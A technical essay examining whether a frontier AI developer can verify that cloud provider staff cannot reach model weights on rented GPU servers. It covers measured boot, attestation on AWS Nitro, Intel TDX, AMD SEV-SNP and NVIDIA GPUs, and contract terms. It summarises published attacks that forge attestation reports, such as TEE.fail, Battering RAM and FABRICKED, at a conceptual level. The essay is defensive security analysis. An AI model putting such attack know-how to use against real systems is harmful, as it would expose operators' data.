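The cloud provider controls the setting that turns on GPU confidential computing, so a developer that pays for this protection has to check that it is getting it. A promise that operators have no access is just as hard to check, because the developer can't inspect the host from inside its guest virtual machine. How much attestation can prove in either case depends on which parts of the server it covers and who signs it.

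### Measured boot and signed reports

A computer starts in stages, with each program loading the next. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next program before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. Software can't write a value of its choice to this register. It can only combine a new hash with the value already there:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. The result depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious program can add entries after it starts, but it can't remove the entry that the previous stage recorded for it.

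These registers traditionally belong to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can also sign their contents. The TPM signs with an attestation key, and a certificate links that key to a permanent key from the manufacturer (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). A remote party follows the certificates back to a company it trusts, checks the signature and compares the register values with the ones it expects.

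A match between the reported hash and the expected one identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An image with an SSH login produces a report as valid as one without. To conclude that a machine has no login, the developer has to know what went into the hash, ideally by building the same image and getting the same hash.

For *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested attestation on early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100s. The testers bundled the Ubuntu operating system's core startup files into one file and predicted its measurement, which exactly matched the register for that file in the signed report. They did not predict the value of the register that covers the virtual firmware's settings, which varies more between starts.

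### Evidence signed by AWS

AWS launched EC2 instance attestation in September 2025 for its rented servers, including those with GPUs (AWS, 2025). The customer builds a machine image designed for attestation. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, this build produces reference measurements of the software and settings in the image. The customer then starts a server from the image and requests a signed attestation document from NitroTPM. If the measurements in the document match the references, the server is running the expected image.

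AWS KMS can make this comparison before releasing a key, or the customer can use its own verifier.

| Part of the server | What AWS's documentation describes |
|---|---|
| Guest image | Measured, including drivers and settings in the image |
| Hypervisor | No measurement for the customer |
| GPU firmware | Files supplied with the driver count as part of the image; no measurement of firmware stored on the board |
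| GPU mode | No measurement |
| NVSwitches | No measurement |
| Management controllers | No measurement for the customer |
| Location | No measurement; the signature ties the machine to AWS but not to a building |

The Nitro Controller does check the main board's firmware at startup, but the customer doesn't receive the result of that check in the document.

These gaps make sense given the product's purpose. AWS says customers could already configure a server to keep out their own administrators, but couldn't verify that a particular server had that configuration. The document works well for this. A bank could use it to show an auditor that none of the bank's own staff can log in to a machine, as long as the auditor trusts AWS.

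### Evidence signed by the chip makers

With GPU confidential computing, the developer collects one report from the processor and one from each GPU.

A confidential VM on Intel TDX produces a local report that outsiders can't check. To make it checkable, the VM passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a protected Intel program outside the VM, which signs it with a key that Intel has certified for that particular processor. The signed report, called a quote, covers the VM's initial firmware, the programs that load later, and Intel's TDX module, which keeps confidential VMs apart from the host. It also shows whether debugging is on.

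AMD's SEV-SNP measures less than TDX. Rezabek and colleagues point out that its launch digest covers only the VM's initial state, and that SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the four registers TDX uses to measure later software. The software that SEV-SNP measures at launch therefore has to check everything it loads afterwards.

**The GPU's report.** NVIDIA puts a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. As Gu and colleagues describe, a verifier then carries out these steps:

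1. It collects five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver.
2. It replaces the last certificate, NVIDIA's root, with its own trusted copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It gets the signed report from the GPU, which contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
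5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the developer knows that the report came from a real NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes this process for Hopper, the report also contains the verifier's nonce and confirms that confidential computing is on.

A developer can run the verifier inside its guest or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. A verdict from inside the guest is only as reliable as the guest's software, so a remote key service should accept it only after checking the processor's report. The guest also has to switch the GPU to a "ready" state before it will run any work. CENSUS found that the attestation report does not include this state, so a remote party can't tell from the report whether the guest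 has made the switch.

| Part of the server | What the chip makers' reports cover |
|---|---|
| Guest image | Initial firmware and later startup software on TDX; initial state only on SEV-SNP |
| Hypervisor | Not measured, because the design treats it as hostile |
| GPU firmware | Measured and compared with NVIDIA's reference values |
| GPU mode | Confidential computing on or off, but not the "ready" state |
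| NVSwitches | Covered in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode; on Blackwell, tenants get no signed evidence of the routing |
| Management controllers | BMC not measured, because the design treats it as hostile |
| Location | Not covered |

Attestation doesn't identify the hypervisor under a confidential VM, but this gap is less serious than the same gap in AWS's chain. A confidential VM encrypts its memory so that the hypervisor can't read it, and the developer can keep its weights secret without knowing which hypervisor is running. On an ordinary Nitro server, the hypervisor can read the guest's memory, so it is the part the developer most needs to check.

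A clean attestation report on the GPU doesn't show that the baseboard management controller (BMC) is free of malicious code left by an earlier tenant. On Blackwell servers, attestation also doesn't cover the Fabric Manager.

### When the provider is the suspect

If AWS installed a hypervisor that copied guests' memory, the developer would lose its weights even though the attestation document was accurate. The developer's image would not change, so NitroTPM would sign the same measurements as before. AWS could also change NitroTPM to sign measurements for an image that was not running.

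Other virtual TPMs share this weakness. Rezabek and colleagues note that a virtual TPM's security is tied to the hypervisor beneath it, and that a compromised host can undermine it. AWS has designed the Nitro System to prevent its staff from tampering with NitroTPM, but a developer who relies on that design is assuming what it wanted to prove. AWS's attestation is useful evidence that a careless developer or a thief with a stolen customer account hasn't altered the server's software, but it provides very little evidence that AWS hasn't.

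The provider can't forge a validly signed Intel, AMD or NVIDIA attestation report for a false configuration unless it breaks the chips' security or gets help from their makers. The developer no longer has to take the provider's word about the encryption, but it does have to trust several chip makers.

Attestation requires extensive trust in the hardware vendors. NVIDIA makes the GPU, writes its closed firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. On the processor side, CENSUS reports that Intel can re-sign attestation keys. CENSUS therefore advises customers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on the result from Intel's attestation service.

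Chip makers also make mistakes. In 2025, Google reviewed Intel's TDX module and found vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed in new versions. TDX reports include the module's security version, so a developer can refuse to send its weights to a machine with an old one. Google researchers also reported a microcode flaw to AMD, which says a guest can use attestation to confirm that the fix is on. Attestation is most useful for this kind of check, because a provider may be slow to install updates without being malicious.

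Some of the provider's own code may also run inside the protected VM. Google supplies the virtual firmware that starts a VM on its cloud. CENSUS could match the firmware's measurement using Google's tool but found the source code partly opaque. Some clouds also insert a paravisor, a layer of software between the VM's operating system and the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues cite Microsoft's Azure, whose paravisor was closed-source until the company introduced an open-source one called OpenHCL. When the source is unavailable, a developer can confirm that the code hasn't changed but can't read it to see whether it copies data.

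The separation between provider and chip maker also disappears when they are the same company. AWS designs Graviton processors and Trainium accelerators, and Google designs TPUs. A report signed by one of these chips would still come from the provider, even if the chip were very well designed.

### Tying the reports to one machine

A valid processor report and a valid GPU report don't necessarily come from the same server. A dishonest provider could run the developer's model on a server with GPU confidential computing turned off and present a GPU report from another server that has it turned on. The report would have a correct signature from a real GPU, but the host could read the weights in the memory of the GPU running the model.

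A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because both servers can respond to the same nonce. The developer needs a link between the reports.

In one method, the guest links the GPU's report to the processor's. The guest exchanges keys with its GPU, checks the GPU's identity and collects its report. It then requests a report from the processor that includes a hash of the GPU's report. TDX has a 64-byte field for data from the guest, which is enough for a hash. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that uses this field to combine the GPU report and details about the machine with the TDX quote. The system also requires later requests from the same VM to come from the same internet address, which makes it harder to copy the VM's encrypted disk and start it elsewhere.

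This link is only as trustworthy as the software that creates it, because a malicious guest could put any GPU's report in the field. The verifier therefore also has to check that the processor report contains the measurements of the developer's approved software. That software should use a GPU only if the GPU that signed the report also holds the keys for the encrypted connection.

Intel's attestation service can check evidence from a TDX guest and a GPU together, but this doesn't by itself show that the guest is using that GPU. Intel describes collecting independent evidence from each, then sending the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU can even be in a remote server. A developer that uses the combined result still needs the guest to establish which GPU it is using.

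Each GPU in an eight-GPU server needs its own attestation report. If the guest checked only seven, the eighth could run without protection and still receive about 250 GB of the two-trillion-parameter model.

Even a correct link doesn't reveal where the server is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about NVIDIA's attestation, and Rezabek and colleagues make it about Intel's and AMD's. Until 2025, many people could treat location as a minor detail because physical attacks on server processors seemed expensive.

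### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device on a server's memory connection. WireTap and Battering RAM target DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, targets DDR5, which newer servers use.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Affected products | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX on 3rd Gen Xeon | Signed reports that looked like those of a real protected program |
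| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Intel SGX on 3rd Gen Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Forged SGX and TDX reports; signing keys copied from an AMD confidential VM |

The costs and results for the first two attacks come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the Battering RAM work took place, gives a similar price of under 50 euros. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Xeon generations.

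SGX is Intel's older form of trusted execution environment, which usually protects a single program. It still matters for confidential VMs because TDX relies on SGX programs to sign its reports.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted the key that certifies attestation reports from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With this key, they could sign a TDX report for software running with no protection. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they used second-hand parts and simple tools.

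The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues copied cryptographic keys from a program inside a confidential VM, which is supposed to keep its contents secret, but they did not report extracting the processor's own attestation key.

The researchers then tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running containers in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A programming notebook application and a language model chat application both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

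The researchers did not break the GPU or need NVIDIA's secret key, because the GPU report was real. It just came from the wrong computer. Forging the processor's TDX report removed the evidence that should have tied the GPU to the guest. Including a hash of the GPU report in the TDX report would not have stopped them, because someone who can forge a TDX report can put any hash in it.

An attacker could extract a signing key from a machine they own and use it to pass off an unprotected machine as safe to a key service. If the attacker also had a copy of the encrypted weights, they could decrypt it with the key the service released. A developer can limit this risk by keeping a list of approved processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that a stolen signing key remains tied to the identifier of the chip it came from, so a chip that isn't on the list would fail the check.

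The attack affects the kind of processor a frontier developer would probably use, since the Intel chips NVIDIA supports for GPU confidential computing are from the 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 families. None of the three teams reported stealing the weights of a large AI model, but a forged attestation report could be enough to obtain the key that decrypts them.

### The vendors' response

Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because the attacks are out of scope. AMD had already taken this position on memory aliasing, the technique behind Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

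Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that NVIDIA aims to protect against devices on memory buses. That goal is harder to reconcile with TEE.fail's results. The processor protects main memory, so NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD to meet the goal, and neither promises to. NVIDIA does exclude sophisticated physical attacks, but the device used in TEE.fail costs under $1,000 and is hard to call sophisticated.

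The processor makers' position is reasonable if the main danger is an outsider but, as with taps on NVLink, it is much less reassuring to a developer worried about the staff who maintain the servers. Chuang and colleagues conclude that TEE users "must ensure they trust their cloud." A developer trying to lock out that cloud's staff would therefore again have to rely on the promise that encryption was supposed to replace.

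### Fixes and workarounds in 2026

No complete hardware fix was available for these server processors in 2026. Their memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value under the same key. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change this with a microcode update. Intel's older consumer version of SGX varied the encryption with each write, but Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

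AMD has issued a fix for at least one physical attack outside its stated scope. In December 2025 it released firmware to counter an attack that could run unauthorised code on the processor's security chip. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a platform-information bit for the fix that customers can check. The flaw is different from those behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

Most other work tries to prove that a machine is in a trustworthy place:

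| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | Works only with SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only with SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Prototype; the verifier has to trust that organisation |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider, through a certified TPM | Depends on a TPM; the prototype covers TDX |
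| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Requires costly checks and a majority vote |

In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the processor's report. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines, which is negligible compared with the time needed to load a large model.

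Rezabek and colleagues combine the confidential VM's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. On a bare metal server, their method also measures the hypervisor, one of the things the chip makers' evidence leaves out. They argue that a provider has good reason not to attack its own machines, because discovery would damage its reputation and future income.

That argument is somewhat persuasive for a company as a whole, but a technician who holds a grudge or has been bribed has different incentives. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, and Rezabek and colleagues trust the data centre to protect its hardware. Their schemes can expose a criminal running a forged "cloud" server in a garage, but not a member of the provider's staff who tampers with a real one.

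The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to showing where a machine is because it doesn't rely on the provider alone. Its members may witness the machine's location or attach tamper-evident radio tags before adding the machine to a shared register. This would help a developer establish where the machine was at registration, but someone would still have to watch for later changes to its memory or circuit board.

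### Forged reports without physical access

A provider may not need to touch the hardware. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software-only attack that breaks AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the main board's startup firmware, both of which the provider normally controls. By changing how the processor routes data at startup, the attacker can read and alter a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attacker can also turn on debugging without the VM's owner finding out. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

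Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD planned to assign it CVE-2025-54510. A developer using SEV-SNP should ask the provider which firmware version fixes it and require that version before releasing any keys. The researchers chose AMD partly because it publishes more documentation. They found Intel too secretive about its equivalent checks to analyse them, so the lack of a matching attack on TDX is weak evidence that TDX is safer.

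Another attack undermines the version check. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors. Someone with this secret could sign a report claiming that a machine has the latest fixes when it does not. Milan is on NVIDIA's list of compatible processors, but a developer that suspects its provider should exclude Milan from its key-release policy.

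## Can a developer verify that provider staff are locked out?

AWS signs the attestation report for an ordinary Nitro server, and the report doesn't cover the hypervisor, so a developer needs other evidence that AWS's staff are locked out. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on making weights harder to steal from GPU memory, describes the general problem that a company renting accelerators controls its own software but can't audit the people who operate the hardware.

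### Five premises

A provider's claim of no operator access holds for a GPU server only if all of these premises are true:

1. The host runs the software that the provider describes.
2. That software gives staff no path to customer memory.
3. Nobody can replace the software without the developer finding out.
4. The hardware is genuine and nobody has altered it.
5. The developer's weights go only to hosts that meet the other four conditions.

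Being fairly sure of each premise isn't enough. If the five premises were independent, a developer who was 95% sure of each would be only 77% sure of all five. They aren't independent, because the provider supplies most of the evidence, and one false account could undermine several premises at once.

A developer would need a signed measurement of the hypervisor and of the code on the Nitro Cards to know which software a host runs, but AWS doesn't provide one. Someone outside AWS would have to read the software's code, test it or check a proof about it to know whether it has a path to customer memory.

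Replacement is harder to rule out, because a single check at startup goes out of date. AWS can update a hypervisor while guests keep running, so a host that was safe when the weights arrived might not be safe a month later. *CloakLM* adds that inference weights stay unchanged in GPU memory for long periods, so an attacker could copy them in pieces and reassemble them later.

Certificates from the chip makers can show that a processor or GPU is genuine, but someone would have to inspect the boards to check for a probe. The developer has most control over where the weights go, since it can encrypt them and decide which machines get the key, but its key service can only base that decision on the evidence it receives.

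Wilson's 2026 presentation lists four items under "independent validation" of AWS's claims, but only NCC Group's 2023 review comes from outside AWS. The other three are the service terms, a 2022 white paper on the Nitro System's design and a 2026 white paper on the Nitro Isolation Engine.

### What AWS promises in its contract

AWS added the promise to its standard service terms in May 2023, when it announced the results of NCC Group's review (AWS, 2023). In section 96 of the version dated 11 May 2026, AWS states that its personnel have no access to customers' content on Nitro instances and no technical means to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" it.

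This wording suits a developer that rents GPU servers, because a P6-B300 is a Nitro instance and the weights on it are the developer's content. The promise also covers encrypted EBS volumes (AWS's network drives) while they are attached to such an instance. Section 96 doesn't mention AWS's file storage, its key management service or Bedrock. AWS also excludes server labels and access rules from its definition of content, so a developer should keep the name of an unreleased model out of both.

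The customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, is looser. In it, AWS promises not to access content except as necessary to provide its services or to comply with the law or a government order. The service terms take precedence if the two documents conflict, so their stricter promise should apply to a Nitro server. But section 96 of those terms describes what access staff have now. AWS does not promise to refuse an order to create a new means of access, although it promises to tell the customer about a legal demand unless the law or the order forbids it.

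A developer whose weights leaked would also struggle to recover its losses under AWS's standard agreement. AWS provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. As far as the law allows, neither side is liable for lost profits or for the value of the customer's content. Total damages can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services involved. A developer that had paid $500 million for its GPU servers in that period could recover at most $500 million, and probably far less, because the value of the weights wouldn't count.

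AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately. The agreement also lets AWS update its services, and AWS promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance. The standard terms don't require AWS to tell a developer which hypervisor version is running.

Frontier developers spend enough to negotiate better terms, and AWS's documents allow for separate agreements. A developer could ask for higher damages, notice of design changes and a right to inspect. Even then, a contract works best when the customer can detect a breach. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to keep prompts private, assumes that a cloud provider will follow the rules because discovered tampering would destroy its customers' trust. But a hypervisor that copied guest memory might leave no trace inside the guest, and the standard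 agreement forbids customers to reverse engineer AWS's services to look for signs of copying.

The clause is still some evidence, because AWS has made a flat statement of fact to all its customers and would take a serious legal risk if its engineers knew it was false. This makes a deliberate, company-wide deception less likely, but it does less to rule out a mistake or a dishonest employee.

### What NCC Group reviewed

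AWS hired the consultancy NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 (Redford, *Public Report*, 2023), and NCC Group did the review in early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023) describe the method in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report. They interviewed several of the most senior engineers on the Nitro team, including the lead developer, and studied AWS's design documents. AWS let them read internal documents using one of its own systems, and they took no copies.

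The reviewers considered what an AWS administrator, a Nitro developer or another employee could do. They concluded that the design fully supported all seven of AWS's claims, and they found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections.

The report describes how AWS limits its administrators. An administrator who needs to use the Nitro APIs gets a digital token that covers only certain resources and soon expires. Quotas limit how many machines an administrator could affect by misusing that access. AWS monitors the logs continuously, and its internal attack team tests the monitoring. Redford and Kuan compare the effect of a malicious administrator to a minor hardware failure, because the administrator could disrupt machines but couldn't read what was on them.

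The scope was much narrower than AWS's summaries suggest:

| Part of the system | Did NCC Group assess it? |
|---|---|
| Administrative APIs and the processes for building and deploying them | Yes, at the level of design |
| Roles and permissions of AWS staff | Yes, at the level of design |
| Nitro Hypervisor | No |
| Nitro Cards and their firmware and software | No |
| EC2 control plane in general | No |
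| Physical security | No |

Redford and Kuan did no hands-on testing or detailed review of the implementation. They would have rejected a claim only if the design didn't support it. They relied on what AWS told them and write that they can't guarantee that AWS built the system as designed. Their review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed its administrative APIs without a path to customer memory, but very weak evidence about the code that AWS's hosts run.

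NCC Group did not test any hosts, with or without GPUs. Redford and Kuan don't mention GPUs in their findings, and they finished before NVIDIA announced the Blackwell GPUs in today's servers. The basic design is probably the same on a P6-B300, but the switches, board controller and GPU firmware create possible routes to the weights that the seven claims don't address.

The review also covers the system only as it stood in early 2023. AWS has since introduced a sixth generation of the Nitro System, which it uses in its newest general-purpose servers. AWS also cites continuous audits and certifications. These can show that a company follows its procedures over time, but a developer can't use them to determine what is running on a particular host.

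Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that outsiders can find it difficult to verify how a provider has implemented its restrictions on operators. They treat AWS's Nitro System as an exception because they say a third party verified it, but the difficulty applies to AWS too. If they mean NCC Group's review, they give it too much credit, because NCC Group declined to vouch for the implementation.

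The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar view of Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments that customers can create within their own AWS servers. Its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) says customers have to assume the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously."

The phrase "reviewed by NCC Group" can refer to very different amounts of work. For Caliptra, the open root of trust, NCC Group evaluated the permanent startup code and the firmware, and Microsoft asked the firm to make sure nobody could bypass the firmware checks. In a 2024 review of encrypted disks on Google's cloud, NCC Group spent ten person-days on the design that protects the encryption keys. A developer should ask what material and how much time the reviewers had.

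### What the Isolation Engine proves

The Nitro Isolation Engine provides evidence about code that AWS has actually written. In older versions of the Nitro System, the hypervisor handles device drivers and AWS's business logic, and also isolates guests from each other. The engine takes over that isolation. It sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the stage-two translation tables, which determine where each guest's data sits in the server's physical memory (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

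The hypervisor still controls when guests are created or moved, but according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, it must go through the engine for any operation that touches a guest's state, and the engine checks every request. This improves protection against operator access, because malicious code slipped into the hypervisor couldn't simply give itself access to a guest's memory if the engine were intact.

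AWS's engineers used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove properties of the engine. For each command, they wrote a contract that states what must be true before and after the command runs, then proved that the code always finishes and meets the contract.

They proved confidentiality through a property called noninterference. Suppose two machines differ only in data that an observer can't see, such as the value in a private register. If the same step makes the machines look different to the observer, the step has leaked something about the private data. For example, a program leaks if it sets a public register to 1 whenever the private one holds a certain value. The proof shows that the operations it covers leak nothing except information that the specification allows a guest to release.

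The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by the time the first servers went on general sale in 2026. These are lines of mathematics, so the number shows how much work went into the proof, and it doesn't measure how much of the Nitro System the proof covers. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, list its coverage in a 2026 conference talk:

| Function | Covered by the proof? |
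|---|---|
| Core commands for managing virtual machines | Yes |
| Turning a guest's processors on and off | Yes |
| Handling of invalid memory accesses and similar faults | Partly |
| Managing PCI devices | Not yet |
| Delivering interrupts to guests | Not yet |

PCI device management matters most for GPU servers, because a host relies on it to pass a GPU through to a guest. The proof also concerns guest memory and processor state, but most of a running model's weights are in the GPU's own memory.

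The result depends on a correct compiler and correct hardware. It also depends on specifications of the Graviton5 processor, the engine's code and the security properties, according to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the proof software. If one of these specifications doesn't match the real system, the server could leak data even if the proof is valid. AWS also tests the engine, which should catch some mismatches.

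AWS has not named any GPU server among the types that run the engine. The first were the M9g and M9gd, general-purpose servers with Graviton5 processors. Wilson's presentation describes the engine's white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", which is much broader than the server types AWS has named. To extend the result to an eight-GPU server with Intel processors, AWS would have to adapt the engine, model a different processor and finish the proofs about devices.

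Even a complete proof would not show the developer that the host runs the proved code. According to Saidi, AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, so they could check the mathematics and judge whether AWS's assumptions are reasonable. But without a signed measurement of the engine, a developer would have to take AWS's word that its servers run the code the inspectors saw.

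### Azure, Google Cloud and bare metal

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have both rented out confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. The chip makers sign the attestation reports for these VMs, which gives developers another kind of evidence. AWS's confidential computing page lists encrypted main memory, enclaves and its own attestation, but not NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode.

Microsoft also publishes evidence about the software inside Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing, a service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft provides a policy, which anyone can verify, that specifies the approved versions of the model, the inference software and the system prompt. A developer running its own guest can write such a policy itself, but Microsoft's is a useful precedent for a cloud company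 publishing a list of approved software for outsiders to check.

Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's container inside a confidential VM and can release secrets to it after checking its measurements. However, outsiders can't see part of the source code for Google's startup firmware.

Model size may be the main obstacle for a frontier developer. The speed tests on Azure and Google Cloud each used a single protected H100, so they don't show that either company rents out eight-GPU servers with encrypted NVLink. A developer with a two-trillion-parameter model would need such servers, along with evidence about the software that programs their switches.

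Confidential VMs also require partial trust in the provider. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential containers, explicitly distrusts the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trusts it not to attack the hardware. This makes sense if different employees do the two jobs and would find it hard to work together, but it offers no protection if the company's management orders a hardware attack.

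Oracle and CoreWeave rent out GPU servers as bare metal. This removes the hypervisor, and with it the most direct way for host software to read the developer's memory. Provider staff also have no login to the system unless the developer gives them one. But someone who controlled the BMC or the systems that prepare machines for customers could start a different operating system, or install altered firmware before the developer received the server.

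With a bare metal rental, the developer therefore has to ask how the provider manages the server instead of asking about the hypervisor. The developer needs to know who can sign in to the BMC, whether the provider can disable its remote keyboard and disk, and how the provider restores clean firmware between customers. The developer should also ask for a physical TPM with a certificate it can check. Without one, a dishonest provider could run a thin hypervisor on a server it sells as bare metal. On AWS's bare metal servers, the Nitro Controller guards the BMC, but that protection again depends on AWS's design.

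### What Apple and Google publish about their private AI services

Apple has gone further for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its larger AI models. It publishes the software images for its production servers and records each image's measurement in an append-only log, a public list whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers that can attest to running software recorded in the log. Researchers can download the images and run them on a Mac to look for flaws.

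This gives outsiders evidence on three of the five premises. The attestation links a server to a particular image, researchers can examine the image for hidden access, and Apple can't deploy a new version without adding it to the log. The user's device also enforces the rule on where data may go. Apple photographs each server's hardware components before sealing it and checks them again at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process.

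Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips that sign the reports, but the log makes Apple more likely to be caught if it runs malicious software. For its servers to pass the check, Apple would have to publish that software where researchers could find it, unless it also subverted its own hardware.

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs in a protected environment. NCC Group reviewed it that year and concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data unless the company as a whole decided to expose it. That is close to the protection a developer gets from AWS's design, which can stop individual employees but not the company.

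Both services are easier to open to outside inspection than a rented GPU server. Apple and Google each own the model and write the software that runs it, and they protect user requests, which usually need protection for only seconds. A frontier developer brings its own software and has to protect the same weights for months. Apple also makes it hard for an attacker to steer one person's requests to a particular server. A developer that rents thousands of machines lacks that protection, because the provider's staff will usually know which servers it rents.

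The closest existing case is Apple's expansion onto Google's servers. Apple is the tenant there, and it uses confidential computing so that it doesn't have to rely on Google's description of the host software.

### What a GPU provider would have to publish

To match Private Cloud Compute, a provider would need to give developers several things that none of the evidence above supplies for a rented GPU server:

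- a public, append-only log with the measurement of every production version of the hypervisor, the management cards' software, the BMC firmware and the program that configures the NVSwitches
- the software images, and enough source code for outsiders to understand them
- a signed report from each host that the developer's key service can compare with the log, both before it releases a key and after each update
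- records of hardware inspections that an outside observer has witnessed, including inspections after repairs
- hands-on tests of a GPU host by an outside company, repeated for each new generation

Published source code helps only if it matches the program on the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to check this for software inside a protected environment, and the same methods would work for a host's software. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can build the program themselves and compare the result byte for byte. They can also use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or a trusted third party can build and publish the program. Reproducible builds are the clearest check but take a lot of engineering, because every build tool has to produce the same output each time.

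The provider shouldn't be the only party that can sign the host's report, since it could then sign for software it wasn't running. But even a report signed only by the provider would help. If the report were false and the truth came out later, the developer would have signed evidence of the lie. At present the developer would have only the general promise in the service terms.

Providers have reasons to resist publishing their software images. Attackers could study the images for flaws, and a company that has spent years on a custom hypervisor may not want competitors to read it. A public log would also record every emergency fix. But Apple has accepted similar drawbacks, and AWS has said it will let third parties inspect the most sensitive part of its hypervisor.

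AWS let NCC Group interview its engineers and read internal documents. A developer that spends billions of dollars with a provider could reasonably ask for the same access for its own security team, along with a GPU host to test. The developer would learn more this way than from any document that is public now, but it would still need signed measurements because the provider would keep making updates after the inspection ended.

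### The evidence for each premise

The table shows what a developer can get for an eight-GPU AWS server rented as an ordinary guest. The last column shows what GPU confidential computing adds where a provider offers it.

| Premise | AWS service terms | NCC Group review | Isolation Engine | AWS's signed reports | GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host runs the described software | **Gap** | Design only; no host tested | **Gap:** no GPU servers | **Gap:** hypervisor not measured | Chip makers sign for processor and GPU firmware; **gap** for switch software |
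| The software has no path to customer memory | Promised | Design of the APIs only | Partly proved, but **gap** on GPU servers | **Gap** | Encryption shuts out the hypervisor, unless the chips have a flaw |
| Nobody can replace the software unseen | **Gap:** AWS may update it | Design of the release process only | **Gap** | **Gap** | Reports show firmware versions at the time of the check |
| The hardware is genuine and unaltered | **Gap** | **Gap:** physical security excluded | Assumed | AWS vouches for the machine | Certificates show genuine chips; **gap** for physical tampering |
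| The weights go only to such hosts | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | The key can depend on the guest's image, but not on the host | The key can depend on the chip makers' reports; **gap** for location |

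## What frontier developers promise about provider staff

A developer has to decide what to promise about its weights even if it can't verify who is locked out of its servers. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy, because Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take its weights if a senior executive wanted them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, disagreed.

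### The argument, premise by premise

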